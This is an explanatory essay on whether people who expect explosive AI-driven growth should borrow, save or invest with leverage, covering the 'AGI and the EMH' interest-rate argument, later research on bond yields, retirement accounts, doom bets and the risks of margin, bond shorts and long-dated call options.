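# Should people who expect explosive AI-driven growth borrow, use leverage or invest aggressively now?

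## What interest rates say about expected AI growth

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean much the same thing. Some people expect it within years. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when it will arrive, and people with short timelines often expect explosive growth to follow, with the economy growing by 30% a year or more, against about 2% today. Some also think AI may end human life. On the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where such forecasts are common, and in a growing number of economics papers, people debate what these beliefs imply for financial decisions.

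The same forecast can support opposite plans. Someone who expects to be rich or dead soon has little reason to save and might sensibly borrow. But if AI takes over most paid work, the gains may go to people who own companies, so a worker without savings has good reason to build some up quickly. A bolder plan is to buy AI shares with borrowed money. Investors measure this leverage as total investments divided by their own money, so buying $20,000 of shares with $10,000 of savings and a $10,000 loan is leverage of 2.

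All of these plans depend on what other investors already believe. According to the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. A person who expects explosive AI growth but sees no sign of it in prices therefore has to doubt either the forecast or that prices reflect what is publicly known about AI.

### The argument of "AGI and the EMH"

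In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put that choice to readers of the EA Forum in a post called "AGI and the EMH". They looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the yield on a 30-year TIPS is a fairly direct measure of the 30-year real rate.

Their reasoning starts from marginal utility, the benefit of one more dollar, which shrinks as a person gets richer. People who expect to be much richer later gain by moving some spending forward to now, when a dollar does more for them. This is consumption smoothing, and it means saving less or borrowing more. When everybody tries it at once, lenders become scarce and the real rate has to rise until enough people agree to lend. Economists write the result as the Ramsey rule:

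r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. The term σ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. At σ = 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, if everyone were certain of it, gives 31%. The risk of extinction raises ρ. If everyone thinks humanity has a 5% chance of ending each year, a dollar promised for next year is worth about 5% less, and lenders want about five points more interest. Both the good and the bad version of transformative AI should therefore push real rates up, which makes rates an attractive gauge. Share prices are a worse gauge because extinction would make shares worthless, and even a boom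 has an unclear effect on them, since higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

Nobody is certain, of course, so Chow and colleagues also built a model with yearly probabilities. For timelines they used the 2022 estimates of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose median date was about 2040: a 2% chance each year until 2030, then 3% through 2036, then 4%. If transformative AI arrives, the model has a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. Without any prospect of it the model's 30-year real rate is 2.8%. With Cotra's timelines it is 5.9%. Other timelines give these increases:

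| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| Cotra's timelines, about 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The percentage points added to the interest rate are close to the yearly chance of transformative AI. An even chance of its arrival within five years is about 13% a year, and an even chance within ten years is a little under 7%. The two are close because a distant payment is nearly useless once transformative AI has arrived. After ten years of 30% growth, people are almost 14 times richer, and at σ = 1 an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth of what it was. After extinction, it is worth nothing. A long bond therefore gets almost all its value from futures where transformative AI has not arrived. This is also why the safety of the AI hardly affects interest rates in the model.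 Raising the chance of extinction, given transformative AI, from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over that year. No real rate in the inflation-linked bond data that the post used had ever gone above 5%. The model's rates are too high, since it gives 2.8% even in a world without AI, and its makers admit this. They base their argument on how much AI raises the rate above that baseline. Market rates showed no increase of 13 percentage points, or even three.

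They concluded that either markets are right, and people who expect transformative AI soon should push back their forecasts, or markets are badly wrong, and people can profit by betting that interest rates will rise and can borrow cheaply until they do. They leaned towards the first.

The post compared the rule with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates went with higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. By that pattern, a US 10-year real rate of 1.6% pointed to average growth of 2.6% over the following decade. The data contain few independent observations, because the periods overlap and the four economies move together. An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), added inflation forecasts from 89 countries and again found that higher expected growth went with higher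 long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that earlier studies found a weak or even negative link, but used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. They report that the June 2026 version of the Chow, Halperin and Mazlish paper still finds the positive link across countries.

The evidence on extinction is thinner. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on existential risk and interest rates, so they relied on studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So people who expect to die sooner invest less in their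 future, but we don't know whether they would do the same if they expected everyone to die together.

### Can anyone profit from the error?

On one view, low interest rates are no evidence against short AI timelines, because even investors who know that rates are too low have no reason to make the bets that would raise them. Their winnings would be worthless if AI kills everyone, and they would hardly need the money if AI makes everyone rich.

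Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before transformative AI arrives. Anyone who rules out an early payoff has to believe both that AI will take over more or less overnight and that professional investors won't foresee it at all. Chow and colleagues added that borrowing at too low a rate is worthwhile even if the market never corrects.

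The second reply applies only to people who can borrow at close to the government's rate, and most households can't. The first is a fair answer to the overnight story, but it assumes that rates will rise when investors start to expect AI-driven growth, and bond yields since 2022 give some reason to doubt that.

A related worry is that the best-informed people may have too little money to move interest rates much. Prices reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their money, and private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when the post appeared. If people with short timelines had $10 billion between them and bet all of it, that would be less than 0.1% of the market. A low rate would then mostly reflect the views of the average wealthy investor.

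The post responds that an error this large would attract outsiders. A three-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of US government bonds alone by about $1 trillion, and skilled traders seldom miss opportunities of that size. The post also cites cases where market prices reflected information before it was public. For example, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the first public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not disclosed that the bombs used lithium.

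The lithium example is a weak parallel. A buyer of lithium shares in 1954 needed a hunch about one metal and could expect to learn fairly soon whether it was right. A bet on 30-year interest rates may take a decade to pay off and can lose heavily in the meantime, as Chow and colleagues concede. Markets are probably least efficient on questions like this, which are slow to resolve, have no precedent, and are expensive to bet on too early.

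### Fast growth with low rates

Other critics dispute the rule itself. An economics blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Growth can bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI delivers a treatment for ageing in 2040, a dollar in 2040 buys something that no sum can buy today, which is a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that such cases exist. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the appendix to their 2026 paper lists models in which real rates need not rise with expected growth, including models with an increasing variety of goods and models with short-sighted consumers.

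Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, presents the most developed challenge in his paper *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted under the same title in 2026. In his model, AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

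The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person whose spending grows as fast as the economy does, while Maresca's model includes people who differ from one another. In the model, as Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI moves wealth towards people who hold shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets, and AI may make their work less valuable. They can expect to be poorer even while the economy booms, and they cannot buy insurance against that. They therefore save more in safe assets, which lowers the safe interest rate.

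In terms of the rule, the g that matters is the expected spending growth of those bond buyers. Take ρ = 1% and σ = 1 again. If the economy grows 11% a year and everyone shares in it, the real rate is 12%. If the marginal bond buyer expects to spend 1% less each year, the real rate is zero. (These are illustrative figures, simpler than Maresca's model.)

"AGI and the EMH" had already argued that inequality matters little here, because even if only a small elite gets rich, its wealth will give its wish to spend early the most influence over interest rates. The unsettled question is whether the price of a safe bond is set by future winners who want to borrow against their fortunes or by future losers who want somewhere safe to put their wages. The growth rate in Maresca's model is also well short of explosive, and Chow and colleagues thought 30% growth impossible without benefits across the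 whole economy. Still, Maresca's model shows that real rates can be low even when investors fully expect transformative AI, which considerably weakens the original argument.

### What yields did around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect directly. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each date to 30 trading days after. To check whether the movements could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

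Yields fell after good AI news, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the news had simply raised expected growth, yields should have risen.

The authors then used Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, to separate good news from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 and was statistically significant only there. Dropping any three releases doesn't change the direction of the result, but dropping some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. The result also holds after controlling for other economic news. Still, thirty events in three years is a small sample, and their windows overlap heavily.

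Under a standard model with σ set to 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world of unlimited plenty) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points, respectively. It is hard to believe that investors became that much more pessimistic about growth, or that much more confident that nothing dramatic would happen, during three years of rapid AI progress, and the authors also look for other explanations.

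One possible explanation, from Maresca, is that the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out. Another is a savings glut, in which AI makes wealthy people wealthier and they save most of the gain, pushing rates down. A third is that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but this fits the data less well because the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

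None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointments were mild. Even around those dates, the forecast on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose slightly on average.

Readers have drawn opposite lessons from this work. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in its title, based on an early draft. The 2026 version concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since something about these releases moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. Both readings are possible. But real rates fell on the dates when forecasters concluded that AI was coming sooner, which is bad news for someone who plans to profit when the market starts pricing in transformative AI.

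### Rates, forecasts and output since 2023

Real rates have risen over the longer run. The 30-year real rate averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). It reached 3.02% on 20 August 2026, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026), and was about 2.95% on 24 September. The 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reported that it was 2.91% on 2 December 2026.

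The 30-year rate has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since "AGI and the EMH" appeared. If AI expectations explained all of it, then under the post's model the rise would imply that investors see a somewhat more than 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Investors would be treating it as a serious possibility, but their expectations would still be far from those of people who expect it this decade.

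But AI expectations probably don't explain all of the rise in long-run real interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied estimates of the long-run real rate, which have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The changes in the three-day windows around AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so the rise through 2025 happened outside those windows.

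Their data stop before the 2026 jump in bond yields, which has several possible causes. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Even if AI companies' borrowing is responsible, it reflects firms' current demand for capital to build data centers and isn't evidence that households expect to be rich, which is what raises rates in the Ramsey rule.

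People with short timelines have so far been more accurate about AI itself. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they were at 94% by September. If experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, bond investors may well have done so too. However, Todd scored predictions about revenue and test results, which are only distantly connected to how much people will be able to consume, and 30-year real interest rates depend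 on that consumption.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years. Investors who bought bonds in 2022 expecting ordinary growth have so far been right about growth, but that doesn't show they will be right over the full 30 years. Cotra's timelines, which bond investors seemed to reject in 2022, gave transformative AI only about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so someone with those timelines would also have expected four ordinary years. Someone who gave it even odds of arriving by 2027 has a year left, and a miss would be only weak evidence against their view, since they thought a miss was as likely as not.

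## How much to save, spend or borrow

### Borrowing to spend now

Chow and colleagues use an extreme example to argue for borrowing. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and expects the same income as now if it survives. If she borrows $10 at a real interest rate of 0%, she thinks there is only a 50% chance she will have to repay it, so her expected repayment is $5. She would want to borrow at any real rate below 100%. At 100%, she would owe $20, and her expected repayment would equal the $10 she borrowed.

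The break-even rate falls quickly as the forecast becomes less dramatic. If the yearly chance of extinction is p, extinction alone justifies borrowing at any real rate below p/(1 − p). That limit is 19% a year for someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within four years, but only about 2.3% for someone who sees a 20% chance within ten years. The US government now pays more than that on ten-year inflation-linked bonds.

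Expecting abundance, like fearing extinction, is a reason to spend or borrow more now. Someone who became a hundred times richer by 2040 would hardly notice repaying a loan then. Popular advice says to take the trip to Italy now, because if AI goes well, the money saved by staying home will add almost nothing to a rich person's life, and if it goes badly, there may be no chance to go later.

Households can't borrow at the rates in the example, because lenders charge them several percentage points more than governments pay. Lenders also look for income and collateral, and won't accept a forecast in place of either. In 2024, the investor Greg Colbourn put the chance of AI killing everyone within about four years near 50%. He said banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, although he had substantial assets. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about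 10%, but he would risk losing the collateral.

The $5 can also mislead, because it is an average of nothing and $10, and everyone who survives to make the payment pays the full $10. The unluckiest borrower is one who loses her job to AI while the world carries on, because she still owes the money and has no wage to pay it from.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and suggests that doomers don't take their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects the world to end within four years and can borrow cheaply, but a weak one to someone who sees a 20% chance of that over ten years, because most consumer loans would still be a bad deal for them.

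### The case for saving more

The opposite advice is based on the risk to wages. Most people live on what they earn from work. Employers and governments need that work, which is partly why they treat people tolerably well. If AI can do nearly every job for less, that need disappears, and income goes to whoever owns the data centers, factories and software.

According to an argument that has circulated widely on LessWrong since late 2024, capital will matter more than ever after AGI. Today it is surprisingly hard to turn money into talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX overtook it despite having much less funding for most of its history. After AGI, anyone with enough chips could run thousands of copies of an excellent AI engineer. People who own a lot at that point would keep their lead, because those who own little would have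 no wages to help them catch up. Governments might redistribute the gains, but large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues, and have very rarely come from deliberate political choices.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings during the transition might be unable to support themselves afterwards without redistribution. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to concentrate wealth among the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

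The usual reply is that money saved before AGI will either be worthless afterwards or be so plentiful that a little more makes no difference. It could become worthless if humans lose control, if there is a war, or if whoever controls the AI distributes resources by some rule other than past ownership. *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post, ridicules the idea that OpenAI shares will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies, and doubts that property rights would survive such a change. If they do survive, a planet may cost what a house costs today, and it makes little sense to go without a decent home now in order to own a whole planet later instead of half of one.

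In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people's earlier wealth would decide how they live in only a "tiny shoreline" of possible futures between annihilation and plenty for all. Alexander thinks people would be fine even in those futures, because some of the people who would become oligarchs have pledged to give money away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has promised 10%, but I would not base a retirement plan on that pledge.

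Wealth might also matter briefly even if AI eventually makes goods abundant. A treatment for ageing could cost millions at first and be cheap ten years later. But extra savings would keep someone alive only if the treatment arrived shortly before they would otherwise die, at a price they could not afford without those savings.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models what happens if everybody saves in anticipation of transformative AI. All households in the model are identical, and when transformative AI arrives, it takes over all human work. Each household then controls AI labor in proportion to its wealth, so a household with 10% more wealth controls 10% more AI labor. Buying capital therefore brings the usual return plus a claim on future income from AI labor.

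With Cotra's timelines the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85%, and with Metaculus forecasts it starts at 16.34%. If households instead share the AI labor equally, the rate is about 3% in both cases. Competition for AI labor raises rates even though everyone is trying to save, because only capital counts toward a household's share. A household that lends its money out falls behind, so it wants a high rate to compensate.

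When every household saves more to secure a larger share of future income, none gains on the others and all consume less in the meantime. In the model, households begin by saving around 80% of output, which Maresca acknowledges is extreme. Nothing like this is visible in actual interest rates. The model is more useful for thinking about one household's choice, because a household that doesn't save more loses its share of the future income whatever the others do.

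### A worked example

The disagreement depends on one kind of future. The rough calculation below assumes log utility (the σ = 1 case of the Ramsey rule), so an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ consumption. A saved dollar is then worth the sum, over all futures, of probability × return ÷ consumption.

The table below uses invented probabilities and amounts for someone who spends $50,000 a year and is thinking about ten years ahead. Its last column compares each future's contribution with the value of a dollar spent today.

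| Future | Probability | Return on savings | Yearly consumption | Value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | none | none | 0 |
| Abundance | 40% | 10× | $5 million | 0.04 |
| Worthless labor | 10% | 10× | $20,000 | 2.50 |
| Normal life | 30% | 2× | $60,000 | 0.50 |

The total is 3.04, so saving is worth about three times as much as spending. More than four-fifths of the total comes from a future with a 10% probability. Abundance is four times as likely but adds almost nothing, because savings grow tenfold while consumption grows a hundredfold.

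If the 10% chance that labor becomes worthless is moved to the normal-life scenario, the total drops to 0.71 and spending becomes the better choice. Saving is better only if the chance of worthless labor is above about 1.3%, so two people can agree on almost everything about AI and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to save.

If a government guaranteed $100,000 a year to people whose labor had become worthless, saving and spending would come out nearly equal. Money that only kept pace with inflation would be worth just 0.50 in total, so the case for saving depends on owning things that AI makes more valuable.

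The three-to-one advantage applies to the first dollar saved and shrinks as savings build up. If this person will spend all her savings in a single future year, the best amount to save is about $5,500, or 11% of her budget. She would want to save more if the money had to last through decades without a wage, but still far less than the 80% in Maresca's model.

The same table implies a limit on the interest rate she should accept. A dollar repaid in ten years matters as much to her as about 50 cents of spending today, so borrowing is worthwhile if she repays at most $1.98 for each dollar borrowed, a real rate of about 7% a year. If she were certain of a normal life, the limit would be under 2%. Her beliefs about AI therefore make borrowing more attractive, enough to justify a cheap mortgage but not credit card debt. Since she values both cheap loans and high-return savings, she will be tempted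 to borrow to invest, which adds the risk of losing everything before the investments pay off.

### Retirement savings

A simple rule from the EA Forum is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement, and to save that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year, and who thinks there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will arrive before they retire, would save $4,000.

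The rule is easy to use, but it assumes that savings are worthless in every future with transformative AI. In the example above, it would cut saving to 30% of normal even though the first dollar saved is worth three times as much as a dollar spent. Its proponent allows exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon or whose employers match their contributions, and these exceptions cover many of the people likely to use the rule.

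A better argument for saving less is that the decision is reversible. In a well-known story, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defense think tank, stopped saving for retirement in the 1940s and 1950s because they expected nuclear war. They were highly employable, so when no war came they could start saving again, in time for a long rise in share prices. People who expect AGI within five or ten years will likewise find out fairly soon whether they were wrong.

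Such a pause is costly but bearable. If a 30-year-old stops saving $10,000 a year for five years, she will have about $240,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% real return. To make up the difference, she would have to save an extra $3,600 a year for the remaining 30 years. The RAND researchers could count on their salaries to catch up, but someone who pauses now may find that AI has arrived slowly, without killing anyone or making everyone rich, and has lowered the wages she planned to save from.

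In January 2026, Elon Musk said on a podcast that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "It won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and expects everyone to receive an income that buys whatever they want.

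If abundance were certain, Musk would be right. With the numbers above, a saved dollar would be worth only a tenth as much as a dollar spent today. But if the alternative to abundance is that labor becomes worthless, his advice makes sense only for someone who is more than 96% sure of abundance. Many Americans also have little to fall back on. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses.

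People who keep saving have to decide whether to use an account that restricts or penalizes early withdrawals. In the United States, this is often a Roth 401(k), a workplace retirement account that people pay into from taxed income. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, withdrawals are fully tax-free only once the account is at least five years old and the owner is 59½, disabled or dead. An earlier withdrawal counts as a proportional mix of contributions and earnings, and the owner pays income tax, and often an extra 10% tax, on the earnings.

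Supporters of these accounts say the money is easier to withdraw than it looks. After leaving a job, savers can usually move it to a Roth IRA, an individual account from which they can withdraw their contributions first, tax-free. Retirement accounts also have some protection from creditors, and many means tests exclude them.

The objection to a Roth account is that earnings withdrawn early are taxed heavily, and if AI shares soar, nearly the whole balance will be earnings. A saver in the top bracket who withdraws those earnings before 59½ pays 37% income tax plus the 10% penalty, or 47%, against 23.8% on long-term gains in an ordinary account. Suppose $10,000 has grown to $30,000. An early withdrawal leaves her $20,600 from the Roth account or $25,240 from the ordinary one. After 59½, the Roth account leaves her the full $30,000. The possible loss ($4,640) and the possible gain ($4,760)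 are almost the same size, so the Roth account is the better choice unless she thinks she will more likely than not need all the money early.

That result is less alarming than a 47% tax sounds, and few people would need to empty an account that had just tripled. Someone with very short timelines may still prefer a traditional 401(k), because it gives the tax deduction up front. For most people, an employer's match is reason enough to contribute, because even after a 47% tax they keep 53 cents of every dollar the employer adds.

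### Loans as bets on doom

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the optimist has to pay first. In January 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to destroy the world.

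This is in effect a loan whose balance doubles in just under 13 years, a real interest rate of 5.5% a year (2^(1/12.95) − 1). Whether it suits Yudkowsky, the borrower, depends on what else he can do with the money. If the $100 earns 1% a year after inflation, it grows to about $114 by 2030. If p is the chance of doom, his expected repayment is $200 × (1 − p), so he breaks even when p is about 43%.

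At a 5% return, the borrower breaks even if the chance of doom is 6%, and at returns above 5.5% he profits even if that chance is zero. Someone who earned 7% would have $240 in 2030, pay back the $200 and keep the rest. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The terms are therefore weak evidence of what either man believes. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view. He had noticed that Caplan always won his bets, and wanted him to have one that he would win if the world survived.

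Later bets are more expensive for the pessimist. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who mainly supports animal welfare, sent €10,000 on Colbourn's behalf to PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe €20,000 plus inflation to Grilo or a charity he chooses. The real interest rate is about 21% a year. If money earns 1%, Colbourn breaks even at a 48% chance of doom, which is close to his own estimate. In 2026 he also accepted $250 from Caplan, agreeing to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. The real rate on that bet is at least 19% a year.

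Critics told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. At 10% interest, he would owe roughly €14,200 at the end of 2027. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him and that a public bet would make people take the danger seriously. He also thought PauseAI could do far more with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028, which is an argument about when to give to charity more than about interest rates.

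The lender's main difficulty is collecting the debt. A borrower who sincerely expects to be dead by the due date has little reason to keep the money ready, and Colbourn heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable. Escrow would solve this, but anyone who can lock away €20,000 doesn't need to borrow €10,000. Grilo relied on Colbourn's reputation instead. He calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised sum to do better than investing in shares, and he expected about 90%. Before inflation, that meant an expected €18,000, against about €12,000 from shares, so by his estimate the interest much more than compensated him for the risk of not being paid.

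People who expect rapid growth can bet on it in the normal way, since the winner will be around to collect. In a 2026 bet on fast economic growth, the philosopher William MacAskill stands to win $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll or lose $10,000. Counting only dollars, MacAskill breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. But if he wins, the world will be richer and he will need the money less. Under log utility, he would need a 33% chance of winning to break even if his own spending had doubled by then, and a 71% chance if it had grown tenfold.

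## How much leverage to take on AI investments

People who expect explosive growth have mostly proposed three ways to profit from it: betting against long-term government bonds, buying AI shares with borrowed money, and buying call options that pay only if share prices rise sharply. Each can lose money even if the AI forecast is right.

### Betting against government bonds

When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage it loses for each one-point rise. Chow and colleagues pointed to LTPZ, a fund of long-term inflation-linked US bonds with a duration of 20 years. A three-point rise in rates would cut its price by about 60%. An investor could profit from that fall by selling the fund short, which means borrowing its shares, selling them and buying them back later for less. They also named TTT, a fund that aims to move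 three times as much each day as long-term US government bonds, in the opposite direction. With a duration of 18, it would gain 3 × 18 × 3 = 162% from the same rise.

These figures are rough, as the post says. Bond prices become less sensitive to interest rates as rates rise, so the 60% is closer to 45%. TTT also resets its leverage every day, so it loses money when prices swing back and forth. If bonds fall 10% one day and regain the whole loss the next, the fund gains 30%, then loses 33%, and ends 13% down.

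Shorting LTPZ has probably earned little since January 2023, even though real rates have risen. The 30-year real rate was up about 1.4 percentage points by late September 2026, enough to cut the fund's price by roughly a quarter. But a short seller has to pay whoever lent the shares the income from the fund's bonds, including their adjustment for inflation. At about 5% a year, those payments total 19% over the period, leaving a gain of around 6% in almost four years, before fees. A professional who earned interest on the cash from the sale did better, but the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose about 80% between the end of 2022 and February 2026.

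Waiting is expensive in most trades of this kind. Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, studied the investors who bet against American subprime mortgages before the 2008 crisis. Those investors paid for years to keep their positions open, and Michael Burry, the best known of them, nearly had to give up the trade when the clients of his fund revolted.

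### Buying shares on margin

An investor who buys on margin borrows from her broker and leaves the shares as collateral. Suppose she has $10,000, borrows $20,000 and buys $30,000 of AI shares, which gives her leverage of 3. US rules limit ordinary investors to leverage of 2 when they buy shares this way, but hedge funds can get more. If the shares fall 10%, she loses $3,000, or 30% of her own money.

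Her lender will require her own money to cover some minimum share of the holding, say 25%. At leverage of 3, an 11% fall triggers a margin call, a demand for more collateral. If she has no spare cash, she has to sell. At leverage of 2, the call comes only after a 33% fall.

A forced sale makes the loss permanent. If the shares fall 30% before she can act, she has $21,000 of shares, a $20,000 debt and $1,000 of her own. To get back to 25% she has to sell $17,000 of shares, which leaves her with $4,000 of shares and a $3,000 debt. If the price then recovers completely, she ends up with about $2,700, while someone who bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost nothing.

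The type of loan therefore matters as well as its size. A homeowner who invests money from a fixed-rate mortgage won't face a margin call when shares fall, though she can still lose the house if she misses her payments.

### Long-dated call options

A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The buyer can lose no more than the option's price, called the premium, and never faces a margin call. *Effective Altruism Investing Strategies* gives an example in which a share trades at $100 and an option to buy it for $80 next year costs $30. A 1% rise in the share price raises the option's value by about 3%, much like leverage of 3. But if the share is below $80 when the option expires, the buyer loses the whole $30.

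Believers in short timelines have preferred options with much higher strikes. In *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, the LessWrong user Sapphire (2025) suggested S&P 500 calls with strikes of 10,000 to 12,000 and expiry dates from 2028 to 2030. The index stood at about 6,100 at the time. A commenter on the post priced the December 2029 call with a strike of 10,000 at about $170, or about $17,000 per contract, because each contract covers 100 units of the index.

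The break-even point was 10,170, the strike plus the premium. To reach it, the index had to rise 67% in just under five years, or about 11% a year.

| S&P 500 in December 2029 | Payoff per $170 option | Multiple of the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or less | $0 | 0 |
| 10,170 | $170 | 1 |
| 12,000 | $2,000 | 12 |
| 14,000 | $4,000 | 24 |

An investor could therefore be broadly right about AI, see the index rise 60%, and lose everything she spent on the option. The index was at nearly 7,000 in February 2026 (Barchart, 2026), so it still had to rise about 45% in less than four years.

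Sapphire argued that these options were cheap even without AI. One commenter calculated that the price of the 2028 call with a strike of 12,000 implied a 1.8% chance of a profit, while the index had doubled in 4.3% of the four-year periods since 1927. This evidence is weak, because the periods overlap and only about 24 separate ones fit in a century. Calls on AI companies cost far more. A two-year Nvidia option would have paid only about 10 times its price if the shares tripled, presumably because many more investors can imagine Nvidia tripling than can imagine AI lifting the whole economy.

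The index options have a wide gap between buying and selling prices, and US holders owe tax each year on gains they haven't yet taken. The bet also depends on AI raising share prices in general, which higher interest rates could prevent. Still, the options can pay off if labor becomes worthless, the future that mattered most in the savings example.

### Choosing the size of the bet

In the comments on Sapphire's post, one reader asked how much of one's wealth to put into such options, and thought the usual rule, the Kelly criterion, didn't apply to a single bet. Another answered that it always applies. The rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. The same size is also right for a single bet if the investor has log utility, the assumption behind the earlier savings example.

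For an investment that someone holds with constant leverage L, the growth rate above the return on cash is approximately:

growth = Lμ − ½L²σ²

Here μ is the edge, the expected yearly return above the interest rate on cash, and σ is volatility, the typical size of a year's swings (a different σ from the one in the Ramsey rule). The second term reflects the fact that a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, an investor who gains 50% and then loses 50% has 75% of her money left. Doubling leverage doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so growth peaks when leverage is μ/σ² and slows with any further borrowing.

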